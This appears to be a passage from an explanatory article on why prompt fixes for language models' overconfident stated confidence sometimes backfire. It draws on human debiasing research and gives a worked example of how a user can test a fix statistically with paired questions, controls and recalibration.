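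Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence on the hard slides and turned slight overconfidence on the easy ones into even slighter underconfidence. The improvement over the untrained group was significant only on the hard slides, where there was more overconfidence to remove. The feedback didn't improve discrimination. Students who received it mostly gave probabilities between 30% and 70% and rarely used 0% or 100%, so they may simply have been following the advice about extremes.

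In an older experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, people who had studied samples of European and American handwriting were less overconfident than people who hadn't, and could tell the two apart 71% of the time rather than 51%. Stone and Opel suspect that their own lecture presented its rules too firmly, so that students expected to get nearly everything right, while the people who studied handwriting had to work out the rules for themselves.

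Giving people more information can worsen overconfidence if it doesn't make them more accurate. In a 1965 study by Oskamp, which Stone and Opel also describe, clinical psychologists and psychology students read more and more about a 29-year-old man and answered questions about him. At first, their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. As they read on, they became more confident but not much more accurate.

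### Warnings and first guesses

Warnings have mostly had little effect on people's overconfidence, just as they had little effect on the forecasts in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment with language models. Fischhoff and Slovic asked people to tell drawings by Asian children from drawings by European children and warned them that this might be impossible. According to Pulford and Colman, the warning reduced overconfidence by only about 5%, and people remained considerably overconfident.

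Urging people to work harder and explicitly warning them about hindsight bias also failed to reduce it in a 1977 experiment by Fischhoff, cited by Koriat and colleagues. In another experiment that year, Slovic and Fischhoff had people write a short explanation of how an event that hadn't happened could have come about, and the bias fell greatly. This may have succeeded where the long lists backfired because people had to explain only one alternative instead of meeting a quota of ten.

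Even arbitrary numbers can anchor people's estimates. In a classic experiment, people first judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than a number from a wheel of fortune. Those who saw a low number then gave lower estimates than those who saw a high one. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that listing arguments against an anchor reduced its influence on experts in a real-world setting.

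People can also supply their own anchor. Suppose someone has to give a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of a river. Such ranges are usually overconfident, meaning they are so narrow that fewer than 90% of them contain the true value. Writing down a best guess first might make the range even narrower by acting as an anchor.

Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, tested the anchoring explanation with 50% and 90% ranges and concluded that their results supported it. But *Does anchoring cause overconfidence only in experts?*, by Bruza, Welsh and colleagues, reports that the ranges in that study became wider when people gave an estimate first, whereas anchoring should make them narrower. A 2008 study by Heywood-Smith, Welsh and Begg found that they did become narrower. Bruza and colleagues consider whether the results differ because experts and novices respond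 differently. Asking for a best guess first could therefore reduce overconfidence in some groups and increase it in others, but two conflicting studies can't establish which groups.

### Where the reversals occurred

The table separates methods that have made people worse from methods that have only failed to help.

| Method | Usual effect in people | Conditions for reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Give a reason for one's answer | None | None found |
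| Give reasons against one's answer, or alternatives to it | Often less overconfidence, partly through better answers; no effect on lawyers' predictions | A quota of ten or more alternatives, shown for hindsight bias |
| List missing facts | Less overconfidence in both experiments | None found |
| See one's own calibration | Often less overconfidence, with no gain in discrimination; sometimes no effect | None found, though students became slightly underconfident on easy slides |
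| Learn which answers were right | Mixed; often no effect | A vocabulary test on which people probably felt they were doing well; deceptively hard practice questions may cause underconfidence |
| Practice without feedback | Depends on the task | Overconfidence grew in predictions about baseball players; underconfidence replaced it in repeated study of word pairs |
| Learn about the subject | Better answers and better discrimination | Confidence rises more than accuracy, as on the easy art slides |
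| Receive a warning or an instruction to be unbiased | Little or none | None found |
| Give a best guess before a range | Mixed | Ranges became narrower in one study and wider in another |

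## Which explanations of these reversals apply to language models?

Some theories of why corrections backfire in people also predict when a prompt fix should fail. They involve corrections of the wrong size, anchoring on a number already seen, and the effort of finding objections. Another possible explanation, suggested by research on models' internals, is that the confidence score a model writes is only weakly related to what it encodes about its chance of being right.

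### Correcting an error of unknown size

In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke described what people need to correct a biased judgment. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) summarizes their conditions: people must be aware of the bias, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their response. A warning can give the direction of the bias but rarely its size.

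Wilson and colleagues tested this with 408 students who estimated the number of doctors in the local phone book. Students who saw no number beforehand averaged 219. The others wrote down a large ID number and judged whether it was higher or lower than the number of doctors. Before making that comparison, some read a correct warning that large numbers push estimates up, and their averages ranged from 487 to 539 depending on the version of the warning. Students who read a false warning that large numbers push estimates down averaged 641. The warnings moved estimates in the expected direction, but even students who read a correct one averaged more than twice as high as those who saw no number.

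People can also correct too much. Richard Petty and Duane Wegener's flexible correction model holds that people correct for the bias they believe they have, whatever their actual bias. In *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (1998), Petty, Wegener and White had 56 students read a speech in favor of a new exam. The speaker had either praised or insulted students at their university. Half the students had little reason to think about the speech and had to memorize a seven-digit number. The other half read that the exam might affect them the next year. The researchers also told some students in each half not to let their feelings about the speaker influence them. The table shows the students' support for the exam on a scale from −16 to 16.

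| Condition | Likable speaker | Dislikable speaker | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted, no instruction | 12.14 | 6.00 | +6.14 |
| Attentive, no instruction | 9.00 | 8.43 | +0.57 |
| Instruction to be unbiased, both halves | 9.29 | 11.64 | −2.35 |

The instruction shifted the difference by 5.7 points on average, and the shift didn't vary significantly between the two halves. A shift of that size would almost cancel the bias in the distracted students. In the attentive students, who had almost no bias to correct, it would create a bias of about five points in the opposite direction. These figures are rough because each condition had about seven students.

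An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 120 students, also varied the quality of the speaker's arguments. The instruction removed the effect of the speaker's likability but did not help students distinguish strong arguments from weak ones. They adjusted their verdicts without examining the speech more closely, much as a model can lower its confidence without improving its AUROC.

Overcorrection can also follow a warning that doesn't name the bias. Khan, Dang and Mack (2014), in *The Influence of Instructions to Correct for Bias on Social Judgments*, asked 130 women to judge a man who suggested that a female student get a tutor. Women with traditional views of gender rated him more favorably than women with egalitarian views did, but a general instruction to adjust for bias reversed this pattern. When the man's remark was plainly insulting, everyone rated him unfavorably.

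Not knowing the size of an error doesn't by itself predict whether a correction will be too small or too large. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *overcoming bias* (2010), Wilson and Brekke report that making people aware of a bias had sometimes removed it, and at other times reduced it too little, reversed it or changed nothing. The flexible correction model makes a more specific prediction because it bases the correction on a belief about the bias. Suppose a prompt says that language models are overconfident by 20 points, and the model lowers its confidence by that amount. By the rule for uniform cuts, this helps if the model's actual overconfidence is more than 10 points and does harm if it is less.

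Two of the reversals in models fit this prediction. GPT-4's ECE rose on business ethics, where it had been low, and a track record made gpt-oss-20B's calibration worse on math, where the model was already almost calibrated.

Another result probably doesn't fit, though it seems to. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) tried SteerConf, the method that combines five prompts, on math problems with three models of seven or eight billion parameters. ECE fell from 0.351 to 0.243 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.195 for Qwen2.5, but rose from 0.149 to 0.463 for Llama 3.1, which had started with the smallest error.

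Llama's accuracy was probably too low for that to be an overshoot into underconfidence. Its token probabilities had an ECE of 0.684 on these problems. A model this small is unlikely to have solved 68% of them, so most of that error must be overconfidence, which puts its accuracy at no more than about 32%. Stating 0% confidence on every problem would then give an ECE of at most about 0.32. Underconfidence therefore can't explain the whole 0.463, and the prompts most likely raised Llama's confidence. The flexible correction model doesn't predict that unless Llama has the direction of its error wrong.

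Warnings about other biases have also had mixed effects on models. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a model that gave recent changes too much weight when forecasting a series of numbers. Telling it to behave like a rational investor didn't help. A warning that named and defined the error only partly reduced it. We would expect this when a prompt gives the direction of an error but not its size.

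*CogBias* reports both gains and losses from debiasing instructions, averaged over three models. Accuracy rose from 16.5% to 24.2% on questions about the illusion of control, but fell from 82.4% to 62.8% on the disposition effect, investors' habit of selling winners and keeping losers. Before the instructions were added, average accuracy was 34% for the five biases with the largest gains and 49% for the five with the largest losses. This only weakly supports the idea that corrections do the most harm where there is least to correct, because selecting the most extreme changes would produce some of this pattern by chance.

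### Adjusting from a number or copying it

Exemplars, base rates and scales all give the model a number before it writes its own. Wilson and colleagues list several theories of how such a number influences people. People might average it with their own estimate, or start from it and stop adjusting at the first value they find plausible. They might also look for reasons why the number could be right. A model can simply repeat the number.

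The table shows three of these possibilities for a hypothetical model that gives 85% confidence for every answer when the prompt contains no exemplar. In the last row, the model's plausible range runs from 75% to 90%.

| Process | Mean after an exemplar of 20% | After 70% | After 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the number on 30% of answers | 65.5% | 80.5% | 88% |
| Moves 30% of the way to it on every answer | 65.5% | 80.5% | 88% |
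| Adjusts from it to the nearest plausible number | 75% | 75% | 90% |

Copying and averaging give the same mean, so distinguishing them requires the individual reports. After an exemplar of 20%, the copying model writes 20% in some reports and 85% in others, while the averaging model writes 65.5% every time. Adjustment to a plausible range differs from both because exemplars of 20% and 70% have the same effect.

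The theory that people look for supporting reasons predicts that a low number will lead a model to write more reasons for doubt, and that the number will matter less if it appears after the model has finished reasoning. The theory doesn't predict how large the shift will be.

Plain copying happens in at least one very small model, Gemma 1.1 2B, but it can't explain what Zhang and colleagues found in 2026. High exemplar scores raised confidence, but with low ones it still averaged 8.4 out of 10. Averaging with a fixed weight could fit the low-score result only if the exemplars had very little weight. Adjustment to a plausible range fits both results if the range is roughly 8 to 10. Both results also fit a simpler explanation, that the models have a strong tendency to write high numbers and the exemplars barely change it.

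Many of the numbers in prompt fixes are instructions or evidence rather than anchors in the psychologists' sense. Miao and Ungar added notes to their prompts to get a wide range of reports, and one note told the model to assign confidence below 20 to most problems. A model that then writes 15 has followed an instruction. A true base rate is relevant evidence, and moving toward it can be correct. The cleaner test of anchoring uses a number with no bearing on the answer, like the students' ID numbers. If a random question number of 12 or 94 shifted stated confidence, neither following instructions nor sensible use of evidence could explain the shift.

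### When objections are hard to find

The students who tried to list ten alternative outcomes showed more hindsight bias. The usual explanation is that they noticed how hard the task was and concluded that there were few good alternatives. If this explanation also holds for language models, asking for two objections will lower a model's confidence, and asking for ten may raise it.

It isn't obvious what in a model would correspond to the feeling of difficulty. A model writes its tenth objection one token at a time, just like its first, and that process need not involve any sense of effort. But when objections are hard to find, later ones may repeat earlier ones or be visibly weaker, and the model processes all of them before it gives its confidence as a number. A long list could therefore make a model more confident even if it has nothing like that feeling.

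One experiment could distinguish these explanations. Using a fixed set of questions and answers, it would ask the model for two objections to each answer in one condition and ten in another. A third condition would show the model the same ten objections as someone else's work, so that it doesn't have to find them. In each condition, the model would then state its confidence in the answer. The table uses invented numbers to show the pattern each explanation predicts for a model that starts at 85% confidence.

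| Explanation | Writes two objections | Writes ten | Reads the same ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every objection adds doubt | 75% | 60% | 60% |
| Difficulty is taken as reassurance | 75% | 90% | 60% |
| Weak objections dilute strong ones | 75% | 82% | 82% |
| Any critical text lowers confidence | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Only the theory of felt difficulty predicts a large difference between writing ten objections and reading them. Ownership bias could produce a smaller difference, so the experiment should also include two objections presented as someone else's. In the human studies, the effect disappeared among people who blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. If felt difficulty also causes the effect in models, telling the model that objections are hard to find because the topic is obscure should weaken it.

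Existing experiments come only somewhat close to testing this explanation. Some prompts have asked for up to ten guesses, but these weren't objections, and the number wasn't meant to be hard to reach. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) has some evidence on the length of reasoning, which might be a rough sign of difficulty. It suppressed or inserted phrases that express confidence, which also changed how much the models wrote. In most models, the estimated effect of length on confidence was close to zero, and its direction varied. If models treated long reasoning as a sign that a question was hard, confidence should have fallen consistently as length increased.

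Miao and Ungar speculate almost the reverse, that strong internal activity during a hard problem registers as engagement instead of difficulty, which would inflate confidence on the problems a model finds hardest. They didn't test this idea, which concerns the effort of solving a problem rather than the effort of finding objections to the answer.

### A weak link between accuracy and stated confidence

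The human theories assume a person's judgment contains something worth correcting. But a model's stated confidence might be only loosely connected to the information it has about whether it is right. Miao and Ungar looked for this information in activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

They gave the models math, trivia and other questions with three kinds of prompt. One asked only for an answer, one asked only for the model's confidence, without solving the problem, and one asked for both. They measured a model's chance of success on each question as the share of 50 attempts that were right. Then they fitted two linear probes, which are weighted sums of the model's activations, one to predict this share and the other to predict stated confidence.

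In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the first probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence. So the model encoded a good deal about its chance of success. But the weights of the two probes pointed in almost unrelated directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular and −1 for opposite, was below 0.04 in every layer.

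Two signals can be related even if their weights are perpendicular, because the activations those weights apply to can be correlated. Miao and Ungar therefore also tried to predict each signal from the ten best directions for the other. These directions explained less than 6% of the variation, so the two signals overlap little.

Miao and Ungar compared a model's average activations on questions with high and low confidence, and did the same for questions with high and low accuracy. When the model only had to rate its confidence, the two differences were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it also had to solve the problem, they pointed in opposite directions, with a similarity as low as −0.63. The researchers call this the reasoning contamination effect.

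The experiment does not fully justify the name. The joint prompt asked for the confidence first and the solution second, and the researchers recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The difference therefore comes from the instruction to solve the problem, not from any reasoning. The experiment also did not test the more common order, in which the model answers and then rates its answer. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) did study written reasoning and found that it increased models' confidence, especially when the answer was wrong.

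If stated confidence has little connection to accuracy, a prompt that lowers it will lower it by similar amounts on right and wrong answers, and will overshoot where confidence only slightly exceeds accuracy. When GPT-5.2 Codex searched for bugs, its confidence fell almost equally on working and failing patches. This weak connection can therefore explain the same overshoots as the flexible correction model, without assuming that the language model has any estimate of its own bias.

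A model's stated confidence can also depend little on its answer. *ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2025) sampled up to 30 answers to each question from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, then compared the probabilities that the model gave to each possible confidence score when shown different answers to the same question. For many pairs of answers, these probabilities were nearly the same. Some pairs may have stated the same fact in different words, or been two equally doubtful guesses, and such pairs ought to get similar scores. But a second analysis found that the models attended less to the answer than to the question when they produced a confidence score.

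An obvious prompt fix is telling the model to consider its own answer. Seo and colleagues compared this with ADVICE, their training method, which teaches a model to give different confidences to right and wrong answers to the same question. The table shows results on MMLU, a set of academic questions they didn't use for training. Each cell lists the results for the plain prompt, the prompt fix and the trained model.

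| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.269, 0.255, 0.086 | 0.508, 0.528, 0.692 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.353, 0.363, 0.287 | 0.515, 0.499, 0.627 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.210, 0.210, 0.056 | 0.501, 0.504, 0.659 |

The instruction hardly changed anything, and it made Mistral slightly worse. Training improved both measures in all three models. We would expect this if the link between the answer and the number were weak, because telling a model to use its answer can't do much when it hasn't learned to connect the two.

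Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found a similar gap in Gemma 3 4B. On trivia questions, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while a probe of its activations reached 0.805. Cacioli first trained the model only on questions where its most common answer was right, so almost every confidence target was high, and AUROC dropped to 0.509. A second attempt, which Cacioli hadn't planned in advance, included the questions the model got wrong and raised AUROC to 0.774, although the model became less accurate. Its stated confidence was then almost always 5% or 95%. Answers given 5% were right 22% of the time, and answers given 95% were right 77% of the time, so its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well but was too extreme in both directions.

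There is also evidence that stated confidence carries information about how a model will behave. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured the confidence of four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, on multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with an option to abstain. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers controlled for token probability. However, stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their analysis of activations suggests that both measures capture only part of a richer internal signal.

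The link may also be stronger in larger models. Miao and Ungar tested models with seven or eight billion parameters and leave open whether their results hold at larger scales. Claude Sonnet 5's AUROC of 0.937 on trivia would be hard to explain if its stated confidence were almost unrelated to whether its answers were right. A weak link is therefore a good explanation for the failures of small open-weight models but a doubtful one for those of the best commercial models.

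### A few favorite numbers

Even a model that tracks its own accuracy has to report it as a number, and many models use only a few numbers. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and Olmo 3 7B answer each of a large set of math problems ten times. Fewer than 5% of each model's confidence reports were below 0.5, and the reports clustered at the same high values for right and wrong answers. The model in *Reasoning Shift* (2026) typically chose 98 or 99 on a numerical scale.

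Training that rewards calibration doesn't easily break a model's habit of writing the same few confidence values. During reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the numbers it writes, so a number it almost never writes gets almost no feedback. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward based on the Brier score, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise. The model had corrected its average confidence by shifting between a few common values. On two math tests that differed by 39.1% in accuracy, its mean confidence differed by only 9.7%.

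A prompt could abruptly change a model's stated confidence if the model always outputs the most probable number. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to writing 95% and 0.05 to writing 40%. A request for caution that multiplies the odds of 40% by 10 doesn't change the output, because 95% is still more probable. Once the request multiplies those odds by more than 19, the output jumps to 40%. If the model is right 80% of the time, it goes from 15 points of overconfidence to 40 points of underconfidence, and no wording of the request produces a number in between.

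GPT-3.5's confidence roughly fit this pattern. It hardly changed with SteerConf's cautious prompt and dropped sharply with the very cautious one, although the very cautious prompt also explicitly asked for low numbers. A better test would change the wording in many small steps and record every number the model writes. If the explanation is right, the mean will fall because the model switches more of its answers to a lower number that it commonly uses, and it will rarely report numbers between the common ones.

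The confidence number a model gives also depends on how it is asked. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) asked for confidence in several formats and found a correlation of only 0.126 between two of them. The researchers had decided in advance that the correlation should be at least 0.60 if the formats measured a stable internal quantity. With so little agreement, a prompt fix that works with one format may do nothing, or do harm, with another.

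### How far the analogy with people goes

The main objection to explaining these reversals with human experiments is that similar behavior can have different causes. A person who lists objections has limited memory, notices effort and may want to appear consistent, whereas a model has learned to predict text and then to produce replies that people prefer. *Could you be wrong* (2025) applies a human debiasing question to models, but says that models aren't self-aware and that their biases lie in associations formed during training. On that view, the question may help by bringing useful text into the conversation, even if it works differently in people.

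Imitation further complicates the comparison. Training text includes many accounts of people who look for flaws in a plan, find none and feel reassured. A model could become more confident after an unsuccessful search only because it learned this pattern from such accounts, and its behavior would then closely match the human result.

A theory can be useful for prediction without describing the mechanism. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues borrowed a two-stage account from research on people and animals, in which a decision maker first forms a level of confidence and then compares it with a threshold. They don't claim that models implement these stages as brains do. The account still led to a successful experiment, in which raising Gemma 3 27B's internal confidence signal made it abstain less often and lowering the signal made it abstain more.

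Results from human studies can also be misleading about language models. Koriat and colleagues found no effect from asking people for reasons that supported their answers, which would wrongly suggest that reasoning before an answer is harmless in models.

The flexible correction model has fit the evidence better so far, but overcorrection in a slightly overconfident language model doesn't confirm it, because any roughly uniform cut in confidence could also go too far. Unlike a uniform cut, the theory predicts that the correction will depend on how large the language model believes its error is. Researchers could test this by telling a language model that it is overconfident by 5, 15 or 30 points, using both true and false figures and keeping the rest of the prompt the same. If the theory carries over, confidence will fall further as the figure rises, even when the figure is false. If confidence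 falls by about the same amount each time, the language model is responding to the warning but not to the stated size of the error.

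## How can a user test whether a prompt fix works?

These theories can't yet predict which prompt fix will help a particular model on a particular task. A user can find out by running the model with and without the fix on a few hundred questions that have known answers.

### A worked test

1. Draw questions at random from the real task, write down the correct answers and settle the grading rule before running the model.
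2. Sort the questions into easy and hard ones by something visible in the question.
3. Put every question to the model with each prompt, in separate conversations and with the same settings.
4. For each prompt, calculate accuracy, mean confidence, Brier score and AUROC, overall and at each level of difficulty.
5. Repeat the comparison on new questions before adopting the fix.

Sorting questions into easy and hard by whether the model got them right with the old prompt would bias the test. The hard group would include every question the model missed by bad luck, and the model would do better on those the second time even if the fix did nothing.

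Suppose an insurer's staff ask a model what the company's policies cover. The insurer tests the model on 400 past questions, 240 easy ones that need a single policy clause to answer and 160 hard ones that need several. The fix adds a request for caution to the prompt. With the plain prompt, the model states either 95% or 85% confidence in every answer.

| Questions | Prompt | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap (points) | Brier score | AUROC |
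|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | Plain | 80.0% | 91.5% | +11.5 | 0.163 | 0.70 |
| All 400 | Fix | 81.5% | 76.5% | −5.0 | 0.144 | 0.70 |
| Easy | Plain | 95.0% | 93.3% | −1.7 | 0.048 | 0.59 |
| Easy | Fix | 95.8% | 78.3% | −17.5 | 0.071 | 0.57 |
| Hard | Plain | 57.5% | 88.8% | +31.3 | 0.335 | 0.60 |
| Hard | Fix | 60.0% | 73.8% | +13.8 | 0.253 | 0.59 |

The fix improves the overall Brier score by 0.019, but all of the improvement comes from the hard questions. On the easy ones, the model was already almost calibrated, and the fix makes the score worse by 0.023. If more than about 78% of the staff's questions were easy, the fix would make the overall score worse.

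AUROC hardly changes because the fix only lowered every stated confidence by 15 points, from 95% to 80% and from 85% to 70%. Lowering the plain prompt's confidences by the same amount would have improved the Brier score by 0.012. The other 0.007 of the improvement comes from six more correct answers, which may be luck.

### What 400 questions can show

The standard error of an accuracy a, measured on n questions, is √(a(1 − a)/n). At 80% accuracy and 400 questions this is 2 points, so another sample of 400 could easily give 78% or 82%. If the insurer had tested each prompt on a different sample, the standard error of the difference would be 2.8 points, and a gain of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance.

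Using the same questions for both prompts helps because questions with the same result under both add almost no noise. Suppose 18 answers went from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong. The gain is still 1.5 points, but its standard error falls to 1.4. A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as more than chance, so this gain is still too small. To detect a true gain of 1.5 points four times out of five, the insurer would need about 2,600 questions, or about 10,800 per prompt with separate samples.

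A user can compare Brier scores the same way, by subtracting one prompt's score from the other's on each question and averaging the differences. In this example, the overall improvement is 0.019 with a standard error of about 0.010 across all 400 questions, so it could be chance. The harm on easy questions (0.023, with a standard error of 0.008) and the gain on hard ones (0.083, with a standard error of 0.022) are both clear. AUROC is much noisier on the easy questions, because the model got only 10 to 12 of them wrong.

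Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this kind of pairing for comparing models or prompts, and suggests asking each question several times and averaging the scores. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, asking twice cuts the variance by a third and asking four times halves it. More repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller also warns that the usual standard error can be too small when questions share a source. On one reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the usual estimate. The insurer would have the same problem if it took ten questions from each policy.

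*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models tested on 164 programming problems. Without pairing, their scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

### False winners

Many users try several wordings and keep the best, which can make an ineffective prompt look useful. If the insurer tried 20 prompts that had no effect, and their chance errors were independent, the best would on average seem to improve the Brier score by 0.019, the same amount as the request for caution. There would be a 40% chance that at least one looked significantly better than the plain prompt. Comparing all 20 with the same run of the plain prompt makes their errors correlated, which changes these figures somewhat but doesn't remove the problem.

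In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions repeatedly, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256 questions, the gap was still 1 to 5 points. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting.

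The remedy is to compare the original and chosen prompts on questions that weren't used to make the choice. Hu and Tang found that using 64 such questions removed the bias on average, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. Users who want to report every prompt they tried can instead correct for the number of comparisons. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this automatically and also estimates how many questions a test needs.

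### Finding out what caused the change

A prompt fix changes several things at once, including the length of the prompt and often the answers. Controls can separate these effects, and the simplest is to run the plain prompt twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar comparison of two samples from the same model to show how large a difference chance can produce.

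A model's stated confidence can vary widely when the same request is repeated. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports that a Claude model's confidence across repeated requests had an average standard deviation of 2 points on one set of academic questions and 13 points on GPQA, a harder set of science questions.

A fix should beat several ordinary wordings of the plain request, since wording alone can change the numbers. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers of Claude Sonnet 5 and a DeepSeek model fixed and reworded the confidence request in two ways, one of which asked for the chance of being wrong. Confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. One rewording raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944, while both lowered Claude's, from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909. Each model had only eight or nine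 wrong answers, so some of this is chance.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* tested ten ways of measuring confidence on eleven models and found most of them fairly robust to rewording. They more often failed by giving similar confidence to answers with different meanings. Ordinary scores can miss this failure. In the paper's simulation, a confidence measure that used each question's actual difficulty but ignored the answer had an almost perfect ECE and an AUROC of 0.83. A fix can therefore improve AUROC by helping the model recognize hard questions, without making it any better at judging its own answers.

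The user can hold the answers fixed by saving those from the plain prompt, showing each one to the model again and varying only the request for confidence, so that accuracy can't change. In the insurer's example, this would reduce the standard error of the Brier difference from 0.010 to 0.006, just enough to distinguish the remaining improvement of 0.012 from chance.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, studied a related comparison, between stated confidence and token probability. They took answers from five open-weight models on four question sets (20 combinations). They measured each answer's token probability twice, once after the bare question and once after the full prompt that had produced the answer, while keeping the answer, its stated confidence and its grade the same.

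| Average over the 20 combinations | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the full prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence ranked the answers better than the first of the two token probabilities and worse than the second. The average ECEs look stable only because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. After the bare question, the two kinds of confidence differed in ECE by 0.304 on average, and changing the context shifted that difference by 0.287. For AUROC, the difference was 0.145 and the shift was 0.189. On each measure, which method was better changed in 8 of the 20 combinations. Most of the shift came from the instruction to give a short guess, so a researcher who reports only whether the prompt asked for confidence omits the main cause of the shift.

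Kim and Kang also checked whether showing a model its own answer again affects its stated confidence. Mean confidence changed by at most 2.2 points in any combination. But the wording of the answer has to stay identical, because on TriviaQA, two correct forms of the same answer differed in confidence by 11 points on average.

A user testing a long fix, such as a record of 50 earlier questions, should compare it with unrelated text of the same length, because extra length alone can change a model's confidence. *Reasoning Shift* gave Qwen3-32B unfinished solutions to math problems and asked for its confidence in them. The model gave the highest possible score to 62% of the solutions when the prompt contained only the problem, 68% after 128 tokens of Shakespeare and 90% after about 16,000. Without the comparison, the user could miss a real benefit of the record or blame its content for harm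 caused by its length.

A user can raise or lower every confidence score in the exemplars, changing nothing else, to test whether the model copies them. The user can also shuffle the scores among the exemplars to test whether the model learns which answers deserve low confidence. If shuffled scores work as well as the originals, the model has probably learned only the format or the range. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) applies the same test to image labels and also counts how often the model repeats the last example's label. That count would work for confidence scores too.

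Cacioli raised Gemma 3 4B's AUROC to 0.774 by training it on confidence targets. When Cacioli shuffled the targets as a check, AUROC was only 0.501, so the targets themselves caused the improvement.

**Stating a false base rate** can show whether the model uses the base rate at all. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) varies the base rate in problems with exact answers. In one version, a test detects 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The table shows the correct probability after a positive result and the answers that two kinds of mistake would produce.

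| Stated base rate | Correct answer | Ignores the base rate | Copies the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 90% | 1% |
| 10% | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 30% | 79% | 90% | 30% |

Changing the base rate shifts a model's answers by the same amount on the log-odds scale whether the model copies the base rate or reasons correctly from it. The two differ only in the level of their answers, so a user has to check the level as well as the shift.

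### Recalibrating the numbers

A user with labelled answers may not need a prompt fix. In the insurer's test, answers given 95% confidence under the plain prompt were right 90% of the time, and those given 85% were right 61% of the time. Staff could read 95% as 90% and 85% as 61%. This would give a Brier score of 0.141, compared with 0.151 for cutting the same answers' confidence by 15 points. Separate conversions for easy and hard questions would lower the score to 0.122. These figures are slightly optimistic because the conversions are tested on the same questions used to derive them, so the insurer should check them on new questions.

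Recalibration needs a few hundred labelled answers and no access to the model's internals. But applying a single conversion to every stated confidence can't improve how the answers are ranked, and it fails when the questions change. On the hard questions alone, answers given with 95% confidence were right only 70% of the time, so converting 95% to 90% would still leave them badly overconfident.

A conversion can also fail when the prompt changes. Kim and Kang fitted conversions for token probabilities in one context and applied them to the same answers in the other. In all 20 combinations, this gave a worse Brier score than a conversion fitted in the right context. With their more flexible method, the average gap was 0.12 to 0.15. They didn't test this on stated confidence, but a user who edits a prompt or switches models should fit the conversion again.

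### Asking several times

Another option is to ask the same question several times and use the share of matching answers as the confidence. This needs no labels, but it requires running the model several times per question and answers short enough to match. It also assigns full confidence to a mistake the model repeats every time. Meyer and colleagues compared each answer with three more attempts at the question. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Claude Sonnet 5, well below the 0.956 and 0.937 for the models' stated confidence. All three extra attempts repeated four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight.

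### Training the model

Training can change how a model evaluates its answers, but it requires access to the model's weights, many graded answers and computing power. It can also leave the model reporting the same few confidence values. Wang and colleagues address this with CalibSFT, which trains the model on examples before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30% of the answers are right, each right answer gets a target of 65% and each wrong one 15%, so the targets still average 30% across all 50. They then balance the examples so that low targets are as common as high ones. Across 16 benchmarks, CalibSFT improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, while accuracy stayed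 similar.

Such gains may not carry over to new subjects. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 on topics held out of training. Part of the increase could come from a change in measurement, because the researchers read the trained models' confidence from their activations instead of from a written number.

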